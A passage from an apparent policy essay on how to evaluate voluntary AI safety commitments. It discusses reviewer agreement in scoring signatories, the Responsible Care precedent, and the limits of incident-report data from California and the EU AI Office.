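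Agreement between reviewers is also easy to test. The two researchers who scored the White House signatories agreed on 76% of their decisions, but they worked only from public documents. If two auditors with full access to the same company disagreed just as often, the wording would be the cause. If they nearly always agreed, loose wording might be good enough.

It will be much harder to find out whether signing makes companies safer. King and Lenox could study Responsible Care's effect because American factories had been reporting their emissions by law since 1987, two years before it began. AI has no comparable record from before the pledges. California's summaries of incident reports will be anonymous, so researchers won't be able to tell signatories from other companies. The EU's AI Office receives reports that identify the company, so it could make the comparison itself, but it would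 have very few non-signatories to include.
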